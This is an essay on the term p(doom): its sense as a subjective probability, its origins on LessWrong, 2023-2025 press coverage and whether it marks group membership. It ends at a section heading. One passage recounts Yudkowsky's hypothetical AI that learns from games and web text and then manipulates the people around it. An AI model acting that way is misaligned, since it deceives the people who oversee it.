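# P(doom) as a Silicon Valley creed: how a probability of AI catastrophe came to be reported as a mark of group membership

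## What p(doom) means and where it came from

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People state it as a percentage, and in and around the AI companies of the San Francisco Bay Area they ask one another, "What's your p(doom)?" The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts his below 0.01 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those who warn that advanced AI will kill everyone, puts his above 95 per cent. What counts as doom, and by when, varies from speaker to speaker. Since 2023 journalists have written about asking the question as the custom of a small circle. Some have described that circle in the language of sects and faith, and in this creed framing, people who swap p(doom) figures are professing a faith.

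### A number for something that happens once

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, rather than a measured frequency. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explanation for newcomers, a p(doom) of 20 per cent does not mean that doom has happened in 20 per cent of some set of past cases. The figure is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that one is inevitable, and a person who names it may be working to lower it. Critics call people with high figures doomers, and some of those people have adopted the label.

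Suppose a homeowner thinks it 70 per cent likely that her house will sell by Christmas. The 70 per cent measures her confidence, since the event happens only once and she can't count how often it occurs. A university handout, *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, credits this view to Bruno de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey, who held that probability is the degree of belief of a rational agent, and that such an agent's beliefs must at least obey the axioms of probability. If the homeowner broke the axioms by giving 70 per cent to selling and 50 per cent to not selling, she would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the house sells, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost her $1.20 and exactly one would pay, so she would lose 20 cents whether or not the house sold.

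Coherence of this kind is still a weak requirement. She could say 99 and 1, or 1 and 99, without facing a guaranteed loss. A sceptic will ask why anyone should prefer one of these numbers to another, a complaint the blogger Scott Alexander takes up in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, a white ball comes out 40 per cent of the time, and a doubter can check this by drawing repeatedly. Someone who gives a 45 per cent chance to people landing on Mars before 2050 cannot check the estimate that way.

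Alexander answers that people make such judgements in words anyway, and that words are less precise. "Very unlikely" describes both reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though a trip to Andromeda would require overturning known physics. His better argument is based on forecasters' track records. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and sell their predictions, might give a 17 per cent chance to the impeachment of a president. That impeachment can happen only once, but the team has given the same chance to many other one-off events, and about 17 per cent of them happened. Forecasters call this match calibration. Anyone who adjusted the team's numbers up or down would do worse over the long run. On this account, a single event can have a probability because the person who assigns it has a record on other single events.

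The argument is weaker for stranger events, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Alexander grants that people are less confident in their probabilities about AI than in those about Mars, but he still prefers a number to an adverb such as "probably". He also points out that a probability doesn't show how much the speaker knows, which matters when people repeat the number without the reasoning behind it. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a bent coin for someone who has no idea which way it leans. Similarly, someone who has thought about AI for years and someone who has thought about it for ten seconds can both say 20 per cent, so Alexander advises asking them how much thought is behind the figure.

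### The circle and its neighbours

The habit of putting percentages on beliefs is most characteristic of the rationalists, a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. They bet on their opinions and keep score. People disagree about why this appealed to Silicon Valley. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one speaker tells Metz, a New York Times reporter who was then writing a book, that the futurist Ray Kurzweil fits his "techno-religion" angle much better than Yudkowsky does, yet never caught on in the same way. The speaker thinks rationalist philosophy looked credible to people already fluent in science and technology. The speaker is sympathetic to the rationalists, but the comparison with Kurzweil is a fair objection to the view that their appeal came from a religious flavour.

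Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources. It overlaps with the rationalists, and many of its members count extinction among the most important problems to work on because so many lives are at stake. Their estimates of p(doom) differ. Of two philosophers who helped found the movement, Toby Ord has given 10 per cent and William MacAskill between 1 and 10 per cent, both far below Yudkowsky's estimate.

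Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took its name as a joke at the effective altruists' expense. Its supporters want AI built faster and dismiss worries about extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sides with them, puts his p(doom) at zero.

### From a forum jibe to a common question

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009, in which the programmer Tim Tyler wondered why it had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". Doom here meant the end of the world from any cause. Tyler suspected attention-seeking. He noted that the astronomer Martin Rees had attracted attention by giving a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*, and that the scientists who keep the Doomsday Clock had shown it at about five minutes to midnight for more than fifty years. In the same discussion he asked what else could explain "the cult of the apocalypse".

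By 2010 Tyler had narrowed his criticism to the Singularity Institute, a charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that raised money to prevent an AI catastrophe. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tyler wrote that anyone interested in p(DOOM) might do better than to consult "a DOOM-mongering organisation, that wants your dollars". Readers voted the comment down to minus four. In another exchange, one user complained that Tyler kept likening people who worried about extinction to doomsday cults, and called the likeness obvious and obviously irrelevant. Tyler denied that it was obviously irrelevant. He argued that end-of-the-world talk had sociological explanations that were "more-or-less independent of the actual value of p(DOOM)", and that people ought to study them to see what they left unexplained. He expected this to disgust "the faithful". Another user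 said that talk of doom was a poor moneymaking trick, since it probably raised less than some earthworm charities and drew ridicule as the "rapture of the nerds".

The suspicion that p(doom) belongs to a cult is as old as the abbreviation. Someone on the rationalists' own forum raised it before journalists did in 2023, and he recognized that his explanation did not settle how large the risk is.

The next known use comes eleven years later, in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of informal and largely unedited chats among people from several organisations. MIRI published the relevant log the following March as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). On 6 November 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, pressed Yudkowsky for a concrete story of how a catastrophe would begin. Yudkowsky described a system that learns from video games and internet text until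 it starts to manipulate the people around it. Shah could see how this led to disaster if the programmers ignored the warning sign, and added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". In rationalist usage, a crux is a point that a disagreement depends on. Shah, who had written that morning that he was optimistic about AI safety relative to Yudkowsky, was using the term to identify a possible source of their disagreement. He did not explain the abbreviation and Yudkowsky did not ask about it. This single remark can't show whether anyone else was using the term.

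Nobody has documented how the term got from Tyler to Shah. A LessWrong reader who searched for uses in between found none. The reader guessed that the two uses were independent and that Shah either coined the term in that chat or picked it up in private conversation shortly before, and invited others to prove this wrong. The guess is sensible because p(X) is the ordinary way to write "the probability of X", so two people could easily come up with the term separately. But it relies on finding no uses in between, and forum searches don't cover private chats or parties.

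Some people blame the whole habit on a LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not work out how to make powerful AI safe, and that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained underneath that the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was sincere.

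Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 per cent adds about one bit, while raising it from 50 per cent to 51 per cent adds about 0.06 of a bit, although both are gains of one percentage point. The scale lets people who think their chances are dreadful still measure progress. In Yudkowsky's dark example, a project that doubles humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity.

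*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a later LessWrong post, reproduces an argument in which a user called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was "a predictable outgrowth" of the discussion that "Death with Dignity" had started. Yudkowsky, who by then wanted people to stop trading the figure, answered that "Death with Dignity" was about changing the log-odds and was not meant to give an absolute number. That is fair, though the phrase "from 0% to 0%" leaves little doubt about where he stood.

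If Orthonormal's claim is about the word, the dates are evidence against it. Shah had used the word five months earlier, and Bensinger's comment under the April post, which Yudkowsky had approved, contains "p(doom)" with no explanation. It is harder to settle whether the post made the word fashionable. The person who posted the exchange half agreed with Orthonormal but put more weight on belonging to "a culture that puts probabilities on things", and there is good evidence for that. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave LessWrong a range of roughly 5 to 50 per cent in 2011. In 2021, a year before "Death with Dignity", Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five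 MIRI researchers who replied were giving p(doom) figures, though not under that name, and their answers were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

The term reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google and began to warn of AI's dangers. In July Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Reporters started explaining p(doom) to their readers that summer. GPT-4 probably prompted this attention, though that is an inference from the order of events. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

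### Shibboleth and creed

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) complains that the term "has become a shibboleth for the X-risk subculture". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. A shibboleth is a usage that shows whether a speaker belongs to a group. The word comes from Judges 12, where the men of Gilead have beaten the tribe of Ephraim and hold the fords of the Jordan. They tell any fugitive who denies being an Ephraimite to say "shibboleth". Ephraimites cannot make the first sound, so they say "sibboleth" and are killed. Forty-two thousand die, by the count in Judges. The word means an ear of grain, or possibly a stream, but its meaning plays no part in the test.

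A creed, from the Latin *credo*, "I believe", makes people members of a group through the beliefs they profess, whereas a shibboleth shows which group they already belong to by how they speak. Christians who recite the Nicene Creed are declaring particular beliefs about God, and most churches would not consider someone to share the faith if they pronounced every word perfectly but believed none of it.

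People who write about p(doom) often confuse its use as a shibboleth with its use as a creed. If it is a shibboleth, the size of the number hardly matters. LeCun shows that he knows the circle's way of talking by having a figure at all, and below 0.01 per cent shows this as well as 95 per cent would. If it is a creed, the size matters because a low answer puts the speaker outside the group. A reader who disagreed with King came close to making this distinction, writing that the belief that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a "1000x stronger shibboleth" than the term. The reader kept King's word, but a belief that marks out the people who hold it is closer to a creed.

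Neither label shows whether a given figure is sound. A danger may be real even if a group has its own way of talking about it and expects its members to believe in it. People who use the creed framing and people who resent it disagree about whether it accurately describes how these numbers pass from person to person or belittles them by treating an estimate as a confession of faith.

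## How news features from 2023 to 2025 described the question

In 2023, journalists explaining p(doom) to general readers described it as a joke that had turned serious, a way to start a conversation, or a score out of 100. Religious language came later, and by the summer of 2025 a few journalists were writing about faith. Features from these years presented p(doom) as a party icebreaker, a sign of being an insider, a score or a matter of faith, and several combined these descriptions. Some that made fun of the custom of sharing a p(doom) still took the danger seriously.

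### The joke, the icebreaker and the score

One of the plainest early descriptions came from a critic of the idea, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (July 2023), he wrote that executives and safety researchers had for some months "been offering predictions, dubbed 'P(doom)'" about a large-scale catastrophe. Eisikovits rejects the predictions without characterizing the people who make them. He thinks the danger is instead what AI will do to people's sense of what makes them human.

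A week later ABC News in Australia ran a feature whose headline began "It started as a dark in-joke" and which suggested that p(doom) might be among the most important questions facing humanity. An in-joke is a badge of sorts, since only insiders get it. But the feature also reported how one insider, Yoshua Bengio, had arrived at his 20 per cent. He put the chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade at 50 per cent, and thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 per cent, so his 20 per cent allows for the chance that humanity fends off the attack. Both inputs are guesses, but a reader who thinks a decade is too soon can lower the first and recalculate.

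The most influential of the 2023 features was *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, by the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose, published on 6 December. Roose wrote that p(doom) had begun as an inside joke on message boards and become a common icebreaker among technology workers in San Francisco. At two events that year, a stranger had asked for his p(doom) as casually as if asking the way to the bathroom. Aaron Levie, who runs the data-storage company Box, told him that the subject came up in almost every dinner conversation.

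Roose also described the question as a badge, less than a month before Isaac King called it a shibboleth on LessWrong. Roose wrote that nobody knows whether AI is 10 per cent or 85 per cent likely to kill everyone, but that people who give a number show roughly where they stand between utopia and dystopia and that they have thought seriously about AI. He called the figure a "social signal" in the quarrel between people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

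His best example came from OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before. Employees passed round a podcast clip in which Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days until Altman returned, said that his p(doom) could be as high as 50 per cent. Shear's full range was 5 to 50 per cent, but the top of it alarmed some employees, who feared that a "doomer" would hold back their work. Because the size of the number mattered, the episode is closer to a test of creed than to a shibboleth. But the staff also had a practical reason to care, since a chief executive who thought the odds of catastrophe might be one in two would have good grounds for slowing the company down.

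Roose asked whether someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent is really an optimist, since few people would board a plane with a 15 per cent chance of crashing. He also interviewed Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and put her own p(doom) between 20 and 30 per cent. She told him that some people give high figures because they expect governments and companies to neglect safety, while others give low ones because they expect a serious effort to prevent disaster. Two people could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different numbers. Roose ended by comparing p(doom) to a Rorschach test, writing that it reveals more about how people feel about humans than about AI.

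Clint Rainey's article for the business magazine Fast Company, *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric*, appeared on 7 December 2023, though some reference lists date it to 12 July, apparently because someone swapped the day and the month. Its headline promised to show readers how to calculate their score, on a scale from zero to 100. "Score" is an odd word for a p(doom), because the people who quote these figures assign them to themselves.

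Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), also from 7 December, gives a figure that can be read in two ways. It describes p(doom) as "a score out of 100", so that 80 makes someone a doomer and 5 means a 5 per cent chance. A few paragraphs later, the writer's own p(doom) is "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on the 100-point scale, but one in 20 if read as an ordinary probability from 0 to 1. The writer calls the figure very low, but that doesn't show which scale was meant, and a reader who repeats it could be wrong by a factor of 100.

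The rest of the piece is mostly comic. The writer wonders whether the strangers who approached Roose were really asking for the "pee room", and jokes about gladly accepting a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking over and killing most humans, the odds given by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, in return for help with emails. More seriously, the writer notes that fear of AI turned out not to explain Altman's dismissal, and says that the tension between people who want to press ahead and people who want to slow down is real.

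### How Roose's article changed in the retelling

In early 2024, Valuetainment, a media company built around the podcaster Patrick Bet-David, published its own version of Roose's report, with small changes. The writer, Connor Walcott, kept the descriptions of p(doom) as an inside joke and an icebreaker, and quoted the Rorschach comparison in full. His article was not hostile to the subject, and it explained what p(doom) means and who had given which figure.

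Roose had reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within 30 years if governments did not regulate AI strongly. Walcott left out the condition, so Hinton's warning about failing to regulate AI seems to be a forecast that applies whatever governments do. Levie had told Roose that his p(doom) was very low but not zero. Walcott reported it as 0, which implies that Levie thinks catastrophe is impossible rather than unlikely.

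Walcott also dropped Cotra. Her point that the outcome depends partly on what people do had prepared the reader for the Rorschach comparison, by explaining why the numbers reflect feelings about people. In Walcott's retelling, the comparison follows a list of figures and some remarks on how subjective they are, so it reads more like a judgement that the figures are only moods. His other changes, by contrast, make the number look more official than it is. He wrote that the industry was "even developing a metric" and that some people had accepted it as "a legitimate guideline for research and policy", whereas Roose had described a shorthand that drifted out of internet forums.

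### A columnist who wanted more people to ask

In March 2024 few readers outside the technology industry knew the term, which annoyed the British columnist Sean Thomas. In his Spectator article *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, he tells readers that they have probably never heard of p(doom) and invites them to try it on their friends. He calls it "a percentage". For him it can't be a mark of group membership, since hardly anyone would recognise it. He contrasts the public's indifference to AI with its long worry about climate change, which he thinks is a much smaller threat. His only religious mockery is of climate warnings, when he writes "Peace Be Upon Him" after the broadcaster David Attenborough's name.

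Thomas takes 18 estimates from the website of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and calls them the figures of "true experts in the AI field". But the list also includes Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the blogger Scott Alexander. Some entries are ranges, one is an average from a survey of safety researchers, and Hinton's comes with the condition about regulation that Walcott left out. PauseAI has a reason to collect alarming numbers, but its list does include LeCun's tiny estimate, which Thomas answers by attacking LeCun's record. He says that two weeks earlier LeCun had scoffed at the idea that companies were close to making video from written prompts, and that OpenAI had shown a system that did so two days later.

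That is a fair criticism of LeCun's forecasts of what AI can do, but a weaker argument about extinction, because someone may underrate the speed of progress and still be right that the result won't kill people. Thomas's main argument is that the people building the technology think it has a serious chance of destroying humanity, and that the public ignores this because it is uninformed and can't imagine extraordinary events. He doesn't suggest that the people who give these figures belong to a group.

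The Spectator, which ran Thomas's article presenting p(doom) as a warning from experts, has also published the opposite view. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* introduces p(doom) as "the pseudo-scientific manner in which some people express the strength of their belief" that superintelligence will kill everyone. Strength of belief is a good definition of a subjective probability, so the complaint must be that putting a number on the belief makes it seem more authoritative than it is. The writer adds that some people with high figures, though they "seem otherwise intelligent", see no point in having children or planning for the future.

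### Dinner in West Berkeley

Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, which the *New Yorker* published the same month, has the most detailed scene of people exchanging the figures. It opens in the West Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies the future of AI. Marantz calls her dinner parties "semi-underground meetups for doomers and the doomer-curious". At such gatherings, he reports, people often start conversations by asking "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon AI will pass certain milestones, or "What's your p(doom)?"

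He defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will wipe people out, on purpose or by accident, if it becomes smarter than them. For the same person, this conditional probability will be higher than a figure like Bengio's, which allows for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive in time.

Much of the article makes pessimists about AI sound like a sect. Its title uses "doomsayers," an old word for prophets of disaster. Marantz writes that they find one another online and often end up living together in group houses, sometimes raising and teaching their children together. He says that their scene "may or may not be a delusional bubble" but is certainly a small world. Retelling can make the group seem even more close-knit. A blogger's summary, *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), describes a single "subculture" of AI researchers divided into factions, whereas Marantz described a few intertwined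 subcultures that argue about subjects as different as DNA synthesis and the welfare of shrimp.

The guests' conversation that evening fits this picture less well. Over dinner, Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who worked on Google's Android, said that people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than humans, and that this seems pretty dangerous. Josh Rosenberg, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute, promptly questioned whether intelligence in itself is dangerous. Grace observed that elephants exist and mice are doing fine. Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, pointed out that rabbits are more intelligent than myxomatosis, the viral disease that kills them. His remark is some comfort if the machines are the more intelligent side, since that side doesn't always win, but it also shows that a threat need not be intelligent.

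Crowley then put p(doom) at "well above eighty per cent". The others were wary of committing themselves and deferred to Grace. She said she was deeply confused, as she thought nearly every honest person was, and could narrow her estimate only to between ten and ninety per cent. She added that even a ten per cent chance of extinction is unacceptably high.

The guests at this table don't appear to have shared an agreed answer, and most of them declined to give a probability. Rosenberg was among those who declined, and his institute exists to produce forecasts, so unfamiliarity with numbers can't be the reason. Grace gave a range that would include almost everyone, and the safety researcher Jan Leike had given the same one. It excludes LeCun, whose estimate on Thomas's list is lower, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is higher. Grace's case for worrying rests on the lower end of her range,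 so a guest at 15 per cent and a guest at 85 would both have had reason to accept it.

The guests visibly shared an interest in the question, a vocabulary and a taste for argument, but guests at a dinner of tax lawyers could have as much in common. Some evidence still supports reading them as a sect. They deferred to their host when the hard question came up. Marantz reports no one at the table who dismissed the danger, and people who accept an invitation to spend an evening on it have already agreed that it deserves one. They also knew that a magazine writer was listening, which may have made them more careful than they are in private, and one dinner is a small sample.

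The mood was fairly light. The guests agreed that one of the most candid responses to ChatGPT had come from the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had told an audience, with a good deal of swearing, that the machines had minds of their own. Crowley conceded that this caught the feeling better than his two steps had. He then read aloud from a 1948 essay by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who hoped that if an atomic bomb was going to fall, it would find people doing sensible, human things. Crowley later complained mainly that the article focused on the people instead of their ideas. The complaint is partly fair, because Marantz gives the argument a few lines in this scene and the apartment many more, but he reports both the worry and the objections to it accurately enough for a reader to follow them.

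### A party where nobody could decline

Grace's guests could pass, but Nicole Levin felt that she couldn't at a similar evening across the bay. Levin, an executive at an AI start-up, describes the evening in *The doom scale*, a column for the Israeli business site Calcalist. It was a house party in a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all work in technology. Soon after she joins a conversation, she hears the question "So what's your p-doom?" She has heard it many times in almost a year in the city, "like throwing out a comment about the weather". The column's text gives no date, but the company valuations in it are from 2025.

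Levin is with Kevin, a researcher at a large AI company, Diana, a product manager, and Ben, who works for a safety non-profit. Diana gives 35%. She says Kevin is at about 60%, though he has just bought a Tesla, so maybe he doesn't really believe it. She also recites famous people's numbers, and says Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is between 10% and 50%, while Thomas's list had him between 10% and 25%. When someone asks Levin for her number a second time, she realises "there's no way to avoid giving an answer". She wonders whether it should cover the end of humanity, global unemployment or an economic crisis, then says maybe 20%, "if only because I'm naturally an optimistic person".

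No other feature better supports the view that the question is a mark of group membership. Levin answers because she has to, doesn't know what event she is estimating, and bases her figure on her temperament. She says everyone there understands that a person's number "doesn't really say much". Her account makes the guests seem more like people knowingly making small talk than like believers.

Levin is less convincing about the effects of the numbers outside the party. She says that people with high figures spend their money quickly and tell their relatives not to save, because the world is ending. But Diana treats Kevin's new car as a sign that he doesn't believe his own p(doom) of 60. If spending can be read either way, it isn't evidence of belief or disbelief. Levin also claims that the figures help to direct billions of dollars of investment. She points to Safe Superintelligence, a company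 with no product that investors had valued at $32 billion, and to OpenAI, valued at over $300 billion. Investors may have bought into both for ordinary reasons, above all the hope of a large profit, and she cites no investor who based a decision on a p(doom).

By then the term was in use well beyond parties. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published in June, calls p(doom) "a term the critics and optimists share". It gives Elon Musk's estimate as 20 per cent and the podcaster Lex Fridman's as 10. It also quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who told Fridman that he was optimistic although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", because a higher risk makes humanity likelier to rally to prevent the catastrophe. If he is right, high estimates of the risk help to reduce it, and a person's p(doom) has to include a guess about how other people will react to such estimates.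 The column asks readers to consider that the worried might be right. If both camps share the term, using it may show that someone follows the debate, but not which camp they belong to.

### Faith enters the coverage

These features describe the question itself as a joke, an icebreaker, a metric, a signal or a score. The word "shibboleth" comes from King rather than a reporter. Journalists mostly used religious words for people who fear AI and the way they hold that fear. Levin, for instance, calls OpenAI's founders "devout believers" in Yudkowsky and refers to his "doctrine", but she describes the exchange of numbers in terms of the weather. The idea of p(doom) as a creed comes from later commentators, who combined the party question with this religious language.

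The clearest example of the second kind is Cade Metz's article of 4 August 2025 in the *New York Times*, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*. Metz wrote about Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference site in Berkeley, and the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering where they sing and listen to readings. Religious vocabulary suits the Solstice, which its organisers modelled on religious services, but Metz also applied it to the rationalists' beliefs. One sentence, which begins "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns", leaves open whether the danger is real. In an accompanying audio commentary he spoke of an argument based on faith, which is harder to reconcile with leaving that question open.

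Eight days later the LessWrong writer ZMD put this to him in an exchange published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). ZMD said that the phrase "their concerns about AI" is still perfectly informative without "near-religious". Metz answered that he writes for lay people, and that members of the community use the same language about themselves, or stronger. His main defence was that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to one that could destroy humanity, yet people say it will happen in a year or two, which takes a leap of faith.

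ZMD accepted that nobody knew how to get there but denied that this made the argument a matter of faith. The research organisation METR had found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. Both remarks are reasons for caution about the forecast, but they don't make it faith, because a forecaster can estimate the probability that a trend will stop. ZMD told Metz that the article would have been fine if it had included what he had just said.

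ZMD's other objection was about Hinton, who puts the danger above 50 per cent before he takes account of other people's views. Hinton plainly didn't get this estimate from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the Yudkowsky fan fiction that drew many people to the rationalists. Metz replied that many of Hinton's former students disagree with him, and that a particular community "has driven a lot of what is happening here". Metz is right that the community's influence is newsworthy, but Hinton's example shows that people can also come to worry about AI without that influence. The students' disagreement is relevant to whether Hinton is correct, but not to how he reached his view.

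In the comments on the transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, readers argued about the effect of the religious language. One complained that Metz had settled the angle in advance by choosing an archaeologist and a nun who teaches theology as outside voices. Another suggested that rationalists hear "near-religious" as "held without evidence", whereas many readers of the *Times* have a religion and needn't take it as an insult. The word could then seem neutral to most readers but hurt the people it describes. That commenter suspected that a reporter who wanted to needle rationalists would choose such a word for this reason, but offered no evidence that Metz had.

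Later that month the Atlantic published Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), which uses people's behaviour to show how strongly they believe in AI catastrophe. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong that he doesn't put money into a pension because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar explanation. Wong writes that such people have issued their warnings "with rather dramatic flourish" and are tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares says there is no time left to build adequate safeguards, so the remaining task is to raise the alarm.

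*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* uses the word "fatalism", which might describe a sect waiting for the end. It also mentions the "apocalypse-minded researchers" who had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and may go on to extinguish humanity. But the subheading describes the doomers' voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", so Wong is partly arguing that readers should listen to them. Giving up on a pension is also poor evidence of irrationality, because someone who sincerely expects the world to end before retirement age has no reason to save for it, even if that expectation is mistaken.

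Metz's claim that insiders use religious language themselves has some support. On 29 August 2025, AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* reported that the industry's talk about AI was "becoming increasingly religious", with examples from some of its leading figures. People who aren't worried about AI use such language too. Marantz quotes a prominent supporter of e/acc who wants to "steal the fire of intelligence from the gods". The AP's examples vary in kind, however. They include Hinton's remark that religion will be in trouble once people create other thinking beings, which is a prediction about religion and doesn't indicate that he belongs to one.

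Religious vocabulary becomes an argument when a writer judges the danger by its resemblance to religion. Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, does not do this in its article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It reports their odds of doom, 99.5 per cent for Yudkowsky and "above 95 percent" for Soares, and describes the indefinite worldwide ban they want on research into the most advanced AI. A commentary published by the Social Science Research Council does make the argument. It places AI doom in a long line of stories about transformation and redemption, finds the prophesied apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The likeness may be real, but the age of a story is a poor guide to whether what it describes will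 happen, since people told stories of plague and flood for thousands of years and plagues and floods still came.

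## The case that the question marks membership of a group

Some of the harshest descriptions of p(doom) as a badge come from people who think AI may well kill everyone. They know the parties and the vocabulary, and they don't want their worries to look like a clique's hobby. Isaac King posted *Stop talking about p(doom)* on LessWrong on 1 January 2024, and his remark about a shibboleth opens a passage on tribalism. King writes that people who worry about existential risk celebrate when someone in power uses their phrase. Their opponents answer with "doomer", and he expects a short insult to beat a complicated philosophical argument. He also says many people now give a high p(doom) to show which side they are on, or simply to start a conversation, and he thinks this corrupts attempts to work out the real probability. "Doomers" then look like a single group, and an opponent can dismiss them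 all as soon as one of them argues badly.

King accepts that such signals can make people feel at home in a community, but objects to using human extinction as one. In the comments he suggested that the phrase matters because most people, he suspects, react to the tribal signals attached to an idea rather than to the idea itself. He hoped that people who reject labels such as "doomer" or "rationalist" could still come to see AI as risky. A reader called Lichdar replied that this had already happened. Lichdar kept away from effective altruism because of its association with atheism, but wanted to slow AI down "before it kills us all".

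King calls his post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and he doesn't count who uses the phrase or why. His only example of a group turning someone away over a number is in a footnote, where he recalls a tweet he couldn't find again. It said that too low a p(doom) could now get a person refused entry to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The tweet was probably a joke, but the joke depends on readers suspecting that a person's p(doom) affects whether they are welcome.

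### What hearing the phrase tells a listener

A phrase identifies a group only if outsiders seldom use it. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a stranger use the phrase multiplies the prior odds that the stranger belongs to the group by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the share of members who use the phrase divided by the share of outsiders who use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the p(doom) circle use the term and 1 per cent of outsiders do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60. At a conference where one guest in ten belongs to the circle, the odds that a particular guest belongs are 1 to 9. If that guest says "p(doom)", the odds rise to 60 to 9, a probability of about 87 per cent. If the term spreads until 20 per cent of outsiders use it, the ratio drops to 3 and the odds after hearing it are 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. A listener who assumed membership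 would then usually be wrong, although members use the term as often as before. If every member used it, the ratio would still be only 5.

The exact proportion of outsiders among people who talk about p(doom) is unknown, but it has clearly risen. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where King also posted *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter said the phrase had become so mainstream that most people who use it haven't read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. By the autumn of 2026 the economist Tim Harford was calling the term "suddenly mainstream", which *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) connects with a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. King's description of the term as a shibboleth was therefore probably more accurate when he wrote it than it is now.

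The ratio also depends on which outsiders the listener has in mind. If a stranger in a village pub asks for someone's p(doom), the question is strong evidence of membership. It is much weaker evidence among San Francisco technology workers, because people there who don't belong to the group also ask it at parties.

One reader, quetzal_rainbow, objected to King that belief in a substantial risk is a far stronger shibboleth than the phrase. This is doubtful as a claim about identifying people. If 10 per cent of outsiders hold the belief, members are at most 10 times as likely as outsiders to hold it, which would make it a weaker sign than the phrase was when only 1 per cent of outsiders used the phrase. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, came to hold the belief without joining the rationalists. But quetzal_rainbow also argued that the belief is a much easier target for ridicule. This objection is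 stronger, because someone who thinks the idea absurd will still think so after its supporters drop the abbreviation. King disagreed but was "not sure exactly why", and guessed that people pay more attention to short phrases than to ideas.

### Yudkowsky's five complaints

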